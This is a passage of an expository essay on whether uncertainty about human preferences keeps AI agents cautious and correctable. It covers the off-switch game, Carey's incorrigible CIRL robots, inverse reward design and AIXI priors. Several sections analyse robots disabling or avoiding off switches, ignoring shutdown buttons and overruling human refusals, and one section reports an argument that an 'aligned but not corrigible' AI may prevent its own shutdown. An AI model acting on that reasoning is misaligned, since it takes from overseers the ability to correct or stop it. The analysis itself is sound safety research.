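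This is what we would expect if, as Michael Cohen argues in his post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, only the prospect of learning makes an uncertain agent hold back. Cohen measures that prospect by how much the agent expects its beliefs to change, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. He believes that the expected information gains over an unlimited future have a finite sum, in which case they must shrink to zero.

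Information gain is only a rough guide to caution, though. Between the first and second rows of the hotel table, the information in Alice's yes or no falls by about half, from about 0.97 bits to 0.47, but the value of asking falls from 8 to 0.5. If the robot's range ran from 10 to 110, it could learn a great deal by asking exactly how much she would enjoy the hotel, but her answer would not change whether it should book.

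Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents the loss of caution as an objection. The hope was that an uncertain AI would let people shut it down because they know something about its goal that it does not, but Arbital points out that the AI may do better to learn what it can by observing people and then pursue the goal itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, to Russell's group at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI would ask people about their preferences, but no answer would stop it making paperclips.

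The robot may also stop deferring long before it has learned everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their model can get information only from the human's decision. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If Alice's old hotel reviews revealed U exactly and cost nothing to read, the robot in the first row could get 18 by reading them, compared with 17 by asking her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how well calibrated the agent is and where else it can get information.

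Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Cohen's post that he did not find fully updated deference very compelling. He argued that if the AI's distribution over utility functions includes the true one and the AI interprets the evidence correctly, then maximizing expected utility seems fine, even if the AI prevents people from shutting it down. Such an AI would be, in his words, "aligned but not corrigible", where "corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

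A theorem by Milli and colleagues supports him. In their repeated game, a robot that acts on the correct posterior does at least as well on average in every round as one that always obeys, and the two behave identically only if the human never errs. If the assistant has correctly learned that the hotel is worth 40 to Alice, and she refuses it by mistake, booking it anyway gives her 40 instead of 0. On this view, a Bayesian would want the robot's caution to fade, because a robot that has learned what people value no longer needs their veto.

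This reply succeeds if the prior and the model of the evidence are right. Shah himself doubts that they would be. He says it seems hard to guarantee that the prior includes the true utility function, and the designer must choose the probability of an observation given a utility function. Cohen adds that the agent would need a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stops learning. Shah thinks this grasp need not be perfect, since a household robot can be useful without finding the best cleaning schedule. But Alice cannot tell from a robot's confidence whether it has learned her preferences or has converged on the wrong answer, and she most needs the off switch in the second case.

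### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs games in which this happens. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the human knows. In Carey's games, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot knows these odds and can learn from the human's orders which case it is in. But in 10% of robots, a programmer's sign error makes the −50 appear as +54.

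A faulty robot estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says and however much it has learned. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she can ever gain.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the robot has set out on the risky path. The faulty robot ignores it, since it still expects to gain at least 2 by continuing. Learning from the human does not help, because every hypothesis in the robot's model class makes the risky action look good. Carey points out that a wrong prior can have the same effect. In the hotel example, a prior running from 0 to 100 would be enough. The robot would expect to gain nothing by asking, and if Alice objected, it would have to attribute her objection to error.

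Hard-coding the robot to obey the button works better. The human can order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys, which gives her a payoff of 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can press the button, it will. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button has a small drawback for the robot, but fails if avoiding it has a small benefit.

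Carey chose these numbers to make the point, so they don't indicate how often such errors would occur. But they do show that uncertainty about human preferences is not enough to keep an off switch working. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior or reward function is wrong. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon instead propose ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above every other consideration, so that no gain on a task can outweigh it. This amounts to an infinite penalty for disobedience, which a designer has to decide to apply to shutdown instructions.

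Milli and colleagues tested a milder kind of misspecification. When they left out some of the features that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more and still did better than blind obedience. They recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also found that a wrong β may change how a robot acts if it uses the full posterior, but not if it uses a simpler maximum-likelihood estimate. So although the exact Bayesian method is best when the model is right, it can be more fragile when the model is wrong.

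One proposed check has the robot obey the first few orders (ten in the simulation) and then calculate how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to follow that order. If the proportion is too low, the robot assumes that its model is missing something and continues to obey. The check improved the performance of robots with missing features without harming the others. The designer must choose the length of the trial period and the minimum acceptable proportion, and both choices affect how much the robot defers.

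Carey describes an error that a check on predicted actions would miss. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad action as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one. During the trial, it watches the human repeatedly choose the good action, predicts her choices perfectly, and concludes that its model is sound, so it starts performing the bad action when the trial ends.

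### Agents that would rather not ask

Neth argues that deference can fail even without a programming error, partly because some agents do not value learning. Good's theorem covers agents that maximize expected utility, but designers may prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or that works with ranges of probabilities. Such agents sometimes refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may also give extra weight to the possibility that the evidence will mislead it. A change meant to make the agent more cautious can therefore weaken its reason to consult a human.

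The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent without this certainty can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sensible agent might well doubt that it will update correctly. Suppose the hotel robot believes that with probability q a fault will make it act on the opposite of Alice's answer. For the range −10 to 90, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41q. Once q exceeds about 1.2%, this is less than 40, the expected value of booking immediately, so the robot books without asking.

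Neth's other reason is that Alice's answer may be misleading, because she might mishear the question or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, then by the same arithmetic the robot stops deferring when ε is above 1.2%. With the range −40 to 60, it would defer for any ε up to about 31%.

Good's theorem still holds for this robot, because a robot that defers to Alice gives up the option to overrule her, which a robot that only learns her answer keeps. If ε is 2% and she says no, the robot's posterior probability that she would like the hotel is still about 16%, and the booking is worth about 2.8 on average. A robot that only listens therefore books the hotel whatever her answer. Listening is worth 40, the same as booking at once, and deferring is worth slightly less.

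One of Neth's referees objected that a robot should not always defer to someone whose answers may be wrong. Neth agrees, provided that the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

The robot's caution depends heavily on the probability that its prior gives to disasters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates the value of deferring for any belief and any human error rate, ε. Acting at once is better when the expected gains that the human would wrongly block outweigh the expected losses that she would rightly block. For a plan that gains 40 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01, the robot defers as long as ε is below about 20%. If the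 probability of the loss is 0.001, it defers only when ε is below about 2.4%. Few designers could say from experience whether an unprecedented disaster has a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

### When the human and the robot know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption but keep a rational human who shares the robot's payoff. In their first example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and neither can tell the other what they know. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives both a payoff of 0.

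| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would be 2.

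The best assistant can defer less to a human who is better informed. Garber and colleagues show this with an example involving three versions of an operating system. When the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks before running code. When she sees the full number, the best assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. With the extra detail, they can run the code in every case except the worst one, but only if the assistant runs one type without asking.

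A less informed robot may also defer less. In another of their examples, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. Only the programmer knows which she is. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can see how many bugs there are asks when there are few or some, and acts without asking when there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it has to average over those two cases, and fixing the bugs is then worth 3.5 to a novice and 0.5 to an expert. Both averages are positive, so the assistant fixes the bugs without asking whether there are some or many. An expert with some bugs therefore loses 1, whereas the better-informed assistant would have asked first.

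Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in practice. In each case the assistant's policy is the best one given what the two parties know, so one can still reply that the lost deference is harmless on average. But greater uncertainty made the bug-fixing assistant less cautious, even though its prior and its model of the programmer were both correct.

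## A robot unsure what its designer wanted

The robot in the off-switch game could consult a human before acting. Most artificial agents get a written reward function instead, and its designer may be absent when the agent meets something new. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted and remain uncertain about anything the evidence does not settle. But to turn this uncertainty into behaviour, they rejected expected utility and used a form of worst-case planning.

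### The written reward as evidence

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that follows her reward function literally will drive through it if that is the shortest route to the target.

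Alice tested her reward function on maps without lava. A function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the fact that she left the penalty out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. To formalize this, let w* be the true weights on the features of a route, w̃ the weights Alice wrote down, and M̃ the training environment. The probability that she writes w̃ is

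P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ) | w̃, M̃]).

Here ξ is the route that a robot following w̃ takes through the training environment, φ(ξ) lists its features (such as the number of grass cells), and w* · φ(ξ) is the route's true value. Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in training. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior over w* to get a posterior.

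The parameter β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Suppose she loses 1 point for each step the robot takes, and the training map offers an 8-step route over dirt and a 6-step route that crosses three cells of grass. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot along the dirt route or one that sends it across the grass, and she writes the first. The robot starts out thinking it equally likely that grass is harmless or that each cell of it loses her 2 more points. With β = 1, the probability that grass is harmful rises to 0.89. With β = 0.1, it rises only to 0.57, because a careless designer might well have written this reward even if grass were harmless. In one of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the robot acts as if it had seen β demonstrations of good behaviour.

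But β doesn't affect what the robot believes about lava. No training route crosses any lava, so the likelihood is the same for every lava weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. The robot is therefore most uncertain about the terrain Alice never considered, as the Bayesian claim predicts, but the prior alone determines how uncertain it is.

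### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava and compared a robot that followed the written reward literally with robots that used inverse reward design.

The task had four versions. In the simplest, the robot had a sensor reading for lava, which had always been zero in training. In another, it had two sensors that agreed about all terrain in training but disagreed about lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. In the remaining two, the robot had no reading for lava and instead received 50 numbers for each cell, with a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice's reward was then either a linear function of these numbers, fitted to 1,000 samples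 of familiar terrain, or a set of weights on the output of a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target.

The results appear in a bar chart without exact figures. Its scale goes up to 40% of runs for the two versions with clear sensor readings and 80% for the other two. Inverse reward design reliably kept the robot out of lava when the robot had a sensor reading for lava, and made it less likely to be fooled by the misleading sensor. The results were much the same when the reward was a linear function of the raw numbers, although neither Alice nor the robot had a category for lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It had to give each lava cell one of three familiar labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell a target.

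These results come from small, artificial maps, but they are good evidence that a posterior can identify a danger the designer forgot. To stay out of the lava, though, the robot also needed a planning rule that made it avoid uncertainty.

### Why the robot planned for the worst case

In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider having the robot maximize expected reward. They reject this because "this will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". Since the reward is linear in its weights, the robot would act on the posterior mean. Instead, they draw a set of weights from the posterior and have the robot choose the route with the highest reward under the worst weights in the set.

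Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 per cell, and each step reduces the reward by 1. The robot can reach the target in four steps, one of them through lava, or in six steps around it.

| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around it | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava was worth 0. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around. It also goes around if the lava is really worth +10, and then it scores 12 points less than it would have by driving through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

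The worst-case rule also required several choices that affect how cautious the robot is, including the number of samples. If the posterior gives a disastrous weight a probability of 1%, then 10 samples will include it about 10% of the time, 100 samples 63% of the time, and 1,000 samples almost always. If the posterior for lava is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the lowest of 10 samples is about −15 on average, the lowest of 100 about −25, and the lowest of 1,000 about −32. The number of samples is therefore a caution setting, and increasing it has much the same effect as subtracting a larger multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

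Designers also have to decide whether to take the minimum over each route as a whole or separately at each step. Suppose the robot knows that one of lava and ice is worth −10 and the other +10, but not which. Ignoring the cost of steps, a route that crosses one cell of each is worth 0 in both cases, so the minimum for the whole route is 0. Taking the minimum at each step instead gives −20, which would be correct only if both terrains were bad, and the robot knows they aren't.

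Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suggest this is because they had only a limited set of samples. The step-by-step version needs one sample with the worst value for lava and one, perhaps different, with the worst value for ice, while the whole-route version needs a single sample with both. With five unfamiliar terrains, each independently bad with probability 1/2, only one sample in 32 would make all of them bad.

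The remaining choice is a reference point. Adding the same constant to a feature of every route doesn't affect a robot that maximizes expected reward, but it can change which route a worst-case planner chooses. Suppose two equally long routes cross one and two cells of lava, and each cell could be worth −10 or +10. Their worst cases are −10 and −20, so a worst-case planner takes the one-cell route. If the designer instead measures lava relative to the two-cell route, that route scores 0 whatever lava is worth. The other route has one cell fewer, so it scores +10 if lava is bad and −10 if lava is good. Its worst case of −10 is below 0, so the planner takes the route with more lava.

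The designer must therefore decide what counts as zero, much as the designer of an impact penalty must choose a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three options:

- giving the starting state a value of zero, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is;
- comparing each route with the average features of the training routes, so that the robot tries to find a route like those;
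- adjusting for how much reward is available in total under each set of weights.

The comparison with training routes worked best. The researchers think this was because the test maps were similar to the training map, and they expect the right comparison to depend on the situation.

They made these choices by comparing the options on the simple side-effect and misleading-sensor tasks before running the full experiment, which is tuning in the ordinary sense. The posterior determined which terrain the robot was unsure about, but the researchers used these tests to choose the planning rule that turned this uncertainty into caution.

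### Asking the designer

A robot that maximizes expected reward does have a reason to stop at the lava if it can ask Alice what lava is worth. It will drive through if she answers +10 and go around if she answers −10. Asking first is worth 0 on average, compared with −4 for driving through at once, so the robot should ask if the question reduces its reward by less than 4 points.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops a method of this kind. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts the reward function of a flight-booking program until it picks the right flight, a direct one for $7. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalize them, because the program never wrongly chose one during training. Ordinary inverse reward design cannot detect this dislike, since it learns only that the direct flight was the best of those available. In the new method,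 Alice chooses between two reward functions that would each lead to an inferior flight, either a $6 overnight one or an $8 daytime one. When she chooses the one that leads to the $8 flight, the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

The method chooses the questions with the highest expected information about the true reward. Questions with small sets of options gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing them by expected information improved the results further. The agent always planned with the posterior mean, without taking a minimum over possible rewards or penalizing uncertainty.

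This supports the Bayesian claim for agents that can ask before they act. However, Mindermann and colleagues simulated the human's answers with the same likelihood that the agent used to interpret them, so the agent's model of the human was correct by construction. The agent also asked all its questions about a single training environment. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, objects that such an agent may still meet unknown features after deployment and needs some protection while it is learning. Liampas has the agent ask about successive batches of new environments and plan cautiously in the meantime. The agent plans with either the lowest sampled reward for each state or the mean reward minus the variance times a preset coefficient, which is a caution setting.

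### Armstrong's defence of averaging

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks that expected utility can produce the right amount of caution even without questions. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he argues that an average over candidate utility functions is already cautious if the candidates have the right shapes. (Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become a poor guide to a goal once someone optimizes for it.)

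Armstrong sorts the variables that an agent might care about into three lists. Some may be valuable in proportion to their amount. Others may be necessary conditions, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which the valuable things are worth nothing. The rest may be disastrous if they fall below zero. Each candidate utility function has the form

U = (sum of the valuable variables) × (1 if all the necessary conditions hold, otherwise 0) − (sum of exp(−v) over the disaster variables v).

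The agent doesn't know which of the listed variables really matter, so it averages over the possibilities.

Suppose a program manages a farm whose current harvest of 100 is known to be valuable. The program assumes that exactly one of four conditions, such as healthy soil or clean water, is necessary for the harvest to have value, and it gives each a probability of 1/4. A new plan would raise the harvest to 120 but ruin the soil. The plan is worth 0 if healthy soil is the necessary condition and 120 otherwise, for an average of 90. The program therefore rejects it, although nobody has set a penalty for harming the soil. If the plan raised the harvest to 140, its average would be 105 and the program would accept it.

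A program that maximized the minimum across the candidates would value both plans at 0 and reject them. Armstrong thinks this is too strict. If the list had 1,000 conditions and only one was necessary, the program would treat all 1,000 as necessary. A program that maximized the average could sacrifice one of them if doing so increased the harvest by slightly more than 0.1%.

The disaster variables make the average behave more like the minimum. Suppose there are five of them and only one matters. If one falls to −5, that lowers the average by exp(5)/5, or about 30 points, and if it falls to −10, by about 4,400. To gain 20 points of harvest, the program would let a variable fall from 0 to about −4.6, whereas a program that maximized the minimum would let it fall to about −3.0. If the designer had given the variable a 1 in 500 probability of mattering instead of 1 in 5, the averaging program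 would let it fall to about −9.2. Understating the probability by a factor of 100 therefore only doubles the fall the program accepts. Armstrong concludes that designers can be somewhat imprecise about the probabilities as long as they don't leave out any variables or put them in the wrong list.

Lavaland can illustrate Armstrong's broader claim that any good reason for taking a minimum can be built into an average. One such reason is that unfamiliar terrain may destroy the robot. If such terrain is harmless with probability 0.95 and worth −100 with probability 0.05, its average value is −5. The four-step route through the lava is then worth −9, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the six-step detour. It would drive through the lava if the detour took 12 steps. The worst-case planner would accept a detour of up to 103 steps to avoid a 5% risk of losing 100 points.

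This is a strong reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the example with −10 and +10, maximizing expected reward doesn't protect the robot because the prior treats lava as equally likely to be good or bad. If people believe that unfamiliar things are more often harmful than wonderful, they can build that belief into the prior, and the robot will then be cautious without planning for the worst case. How often unfamiliar terrain is harmful is also, at least in principle, a question of fact, unlike how many samples a worst-case planner should use.

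### Where the caution comes from

Armstrong's method still relies on the designer to choose the lists. Suppose the designer had listed soil health as possibly valuable, with the same probability of 1/4, instead of as a possible necessary condition. If the new plan lowers soil health by 30 points and raises the harvest by 20, the average loss from the soil is only 7.5, less than the gain of 20, so the program ruins the soil. The probability that soil matters is unchanged, but the designer has chosen a different shape for the utility function. Armstrong recognizes that putting a variable in the wrong list can be as harmful as omitting it.

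Imprecise probabilities also do more harm for necessary conditions than for disasters. If the probability that healthy soil is necessary is 1/4, the program needs a 33% larger harvest before it will sacrifice the soil. If the probability is 1/1,000, an increase of about 0.1% is enough. When a designer believes that a condition might be necessary but has little idea how likely this is, the designer's guess largely determines how cautious the program is.

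*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a critique of Armstrong's earlier writing on the subject, argues that averaging over candidate utility functions gives an agent only a weak incentive to hedge. Suppose the true utility function has a weight of 0.2, and an action raises every other candidate by 10 points but lowers the true one by 30. The weighted average rises by 2, so the agent takes the action. A true utility function with a weight below 1/2 is therefore not guaranteed any consideration, because a large enough gain on the others can always outweigh a loss on it.

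In the discussion below the essay, its author describes an AI that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. If an object that served as both were less efficient to make, the AI might fill the universe with only paperclips or only staples. Armstrong replied that the argument works only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. If utility falls steeply when something important runs short, an agent that averages over the possible utility functions will usually avoid large losses.

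Both are right, depending on the curvature of the utility function. Suppose that using all available resources for paperclips is worth 1 if paperclips are the goal and 0 if staples are. With linear utility, making only paperclips and dividing the resources equally are both worth 0.5 on average. If utility is instead the square root of the fraction of resources devoted to the true goal, making only paperclips is still worth 0.5, but dividing them equally is worth about 0.71, so an AI that averages over the two goals will hedge. The posterior is the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of curvature determines whether the AI is cautious, as curvature did for the investor with exponential utility.

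Taking a minimum does no better than averaging when every candidate omits a variable. If soil health is missing from all three lists, both rules value the farm's new plan at 120. Armstrong accepts that the true utility function must be among the candidates. He hopes to guarantee this by defining human preferences as whatever a specified process constructs, and by using a set of candidates large enough to leave nothing out. The essay's author doubts that people have an exact utility function, and would prefer methods that work even when none of the hypotheses is true.

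Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe similar limits to their own method. They use linear reward functions, and if the robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear function of those amounts would match what Alice wants. They also assume that her mistakes are independent, so they don't model a designer who repeats the same kind of mistake.

The enemy who mines the roads in the earlier objection to Armstrong creates a different difficulty. Suppose a driver loses 1 by taking the short road, 3 by taking the long road, and another 10 by hitting a mine, and the enemy can mine only one road. If the driver gives each road a probability of 1/2 of being mined, the expected loss is 6 on the short road and 8 on the long one, so the driver takes the short road. An enemy who predicts this choice will mine the short road, and the driver will lose 11. A driver who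 chooses by tossing a coin loses 7 on average, whichever road is mined.

A Bayesian can reply that the driver had the wrong prior. An enemy who plays well will mine the short road with probability 0.6, which gives both roads an expected cost of 7. But a driver with this prior has no reason to toss a coin, since every way of choosing is equally good against an enemy whose probabilities are fixed. The coin helps only because it prevents the enemy from predicting the choice, so to see its value the driver would have to model how the enemy responds to the driver's method of choosing. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* also argues that protection against an adversary seems to require randomization, which a simple average over utility functions does not supply.

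### Mixing expected return with tail risk

Brown, Niekum and Petrik looked for a compromise between averaging and worst-case planning. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), they argue that a robot that avoids a patch of red flooring because it might be lava is too conservative, while a robot that considers only the average can be reckless. Their agent learns a posterior over reward functions R, for example from demonstrations, and then chooses the policy π that maximizes

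λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)].

Here ψ is a measure of how well the policy does, and CVaR is conditional value-at-risk. Brown and colleagues define α so that α = 0.95 gives the average over the worst 5% of cases. With λ = 1 the agent maximizes expected return, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. (A larger λ therefore makes this agent less cautious, whereas a larger λ in the impact penalty made an agent more cautious.)

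If lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 and α is 0.95, the route through it scores −4λ − 14(1 − λ). This is better than the detour's score of −6 when λ is above 0.8. The value of α matters more when the bad case is rare. If the probability that lava is worth −10 is only 1% and λ is 0, the worst 5% of cases at α = 0.95 include some in which lava is good, so the route scores +2 and the robot takes it. At α = 0.99, the route scores −14 and the robot takes the detour.

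Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory that must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving a machine alone had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially for older machines. With α = 0.99 and λ = 1, the agent never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduced the risk of very high costs for a small loss in expected return.

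The designer also has to choose ψ, which can be either the policy's return or the amount by which that return exceeds the demonstrator's. In another test, a demonstrator had crossed only white cells, leaving the cost of red cells uncertain. At λ = 0, an agent that compared itself with the demonstrator avoided red cells completely, while an agent that considered only its own return took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might be costly too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. As in Lavaland, the reference point helped determine which option counted as cautious. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and to environments whose dynamics the agent doesn't know, again with a weighted mix of expected return and tail risk.

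Brown and colleagues treat the level of caution as something to tune, and argue that it should depend on the application. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. A Bayesian could reply that this difference belongs in the rewards. If a crash is a million times worse than a badly cleaned floor, a car that maximizes expected reward will be much more careful than a vacuum cleaner that does the same. This reply is convincing when the designer knows roughly how good or bad the outcomes are. It is less helpful when the agent is uncertain about the reward function itself, because the designer then has to put the possibility of a very large loss into the prior.

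In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on when planning for bad cases is useful. They gave agents five short demonstrations in each of 100 random grid worlds. For each of three methods of estimating the posterior, they compared policies that maximized expected return with policies that maximized the average return over the worst 10% of cases. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

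| Method of estimating the posterior | True return when maximizing expected return | True return when planning for the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling from the true posterior | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Their own, faster approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| An older, overconfident approximation | −22.2 | 36.7 |

When the posterior was accurate, planning for the worst 10% made almost no difference to the true return. It lowered the expected return under the true posterior from 112.1 to 107.7, and raised the average of the worst 10% of cases from 59.9 to 62.1. The older approximation was badly wrong. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, and an agent that maximized expected return under it did worse than one that acted at random. Planning for bad cases helped that agent do much better, though still far worse than the others.

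These results fit the Bayesian claim quite well, since an agent with an accurate posterior gained little from extra caution. They also suggest that a caution setting can protect against a wrong posterior, though the evidence for this comes only from one faulty approximation in small grid worlds. The extra caution made the agent with the better approximation perform slightly worse, so a designer who doesn't know how accurate the posterior is can't tell from these results whether to add it.

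## A universal learning agent with a chosen prior

The farm program could not predict that a new seed might exhaust the soil, because its model class contained no such possibility. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a theoretical Bayesian agent that maximizes its expected total reward. Its model class contains every computable environment, meaning every way of responding to the agent's actions that a computer program could simulate. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it to study what an ideal learning agent would do.

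AIXI does not face misspecification as long as the world is computable, and it has no penalty weight. The designer chooses only the reward, the prior, and how heavily to discount later rewards. The usual prior favours simple environments by giving each one a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore gets about 1,000 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

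In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a version of the claim that such an agent needs no caution setting. They say that AIXI solves the problem of when to explore "automatically, or rather, implicitly". It explores when it expects the information to raise its later rewards, and stops once it is certain enough. They also call its preference for simple environments "not an arbitrary choice". But they define AIXI's optimality relative to its prior, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior.

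Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this guarantees little. For almost any policy, even doing nothing, they can construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it.

### A prior that makes the agent obey

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a farm program earns 0.3 a year by sowing the old seed. The program assigns probability 0.1 to a world in which a new seed would earn 0.9 every year, and 0.9 to a world in which sowing anything but the old seed ruins the soil and earns 0 forever. Switching has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 a year, which is less than 0.3, so the program sows the old seed.

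The harvest gives the program no evidence about the new seed, because the old seed yields the same in both worlds. Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number, which leaves them at 0.1 and 0.9. The program therefore faces the same choice every year and never switches. If the soil was never at risk, it gives up two-thirds of what it could have earned, because its belief keeps it from planting the one crop of new seed that would have corrected that belief.

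Leike and Hutter call a prior of this kind *dogmatic*, and their construction works for any computable policy π. Let ξ be AIXI's ordinary mixture, the average of all the environments in its class weighted by some prior. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. A program can produce ν because π is computable, so ν is already in the model class. The dogmatic prior gives it extra weight:

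ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Only their ratio matters.) This prior is still *universal*, meaning that it gives every environment in the class some probability.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at 1 to ε, and the posterior probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Following π is worth the same under both. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most

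ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. In the farm example, ε = 1/9, so the trap has probability 0.9. If soil exhaustion gradually cut the old seed's expected reward below 0.09, the program would switch, because switching would then risk little reward.

Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove three results. All three assume finitely many possible actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights with a finite sum.

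- Theorem 7: for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which π's next action is the only optimal one, provided that the agent has followed π so far and expects more than ε from continuing.
- Corollary 8: for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's expected discounted reward from the start differs from π's by less than ε in every environment, even an uncomputable one.
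- Corollary 9: if the agent cares only about its first m steps, then for any policy, computable or not, there is a universal prior under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones for all m steps, provided that the agent has followed it so far.

Corollary 8 holds regardless of how well π is doing. Discounting makes rewards after some step k negligible, and there are only finitely many possible histories of k steps, so the designer can choose an ε small enough to cover them all.

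In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to a policy that gets only one digit in three right, although random guessing would get half right. AIXI deviates from the policy if it values only the current step's reward, because following the policy earns almost nothing when the policy is about to get a digit wrong. How strongly the prior holds AIXI to the policy therefore depends on how AIXI discounts future rewards, and Genewein and colleagues accept that no discounting scheme is uniquely correct.

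### A prior that makes the agent reckless

The same construction can produce the opposite behaviour if the extra environment gives a reward of 1 every year after a deviation and has a prior probability of 0.9. Even if the old seed earns 0.8 a year, the expected reward from switching is at least 0.9 a year, so the program sows the new seed in the first year. If the new seed does ruin the soil, the program learns at once that its prior was wrong, but it can't restore the soil.

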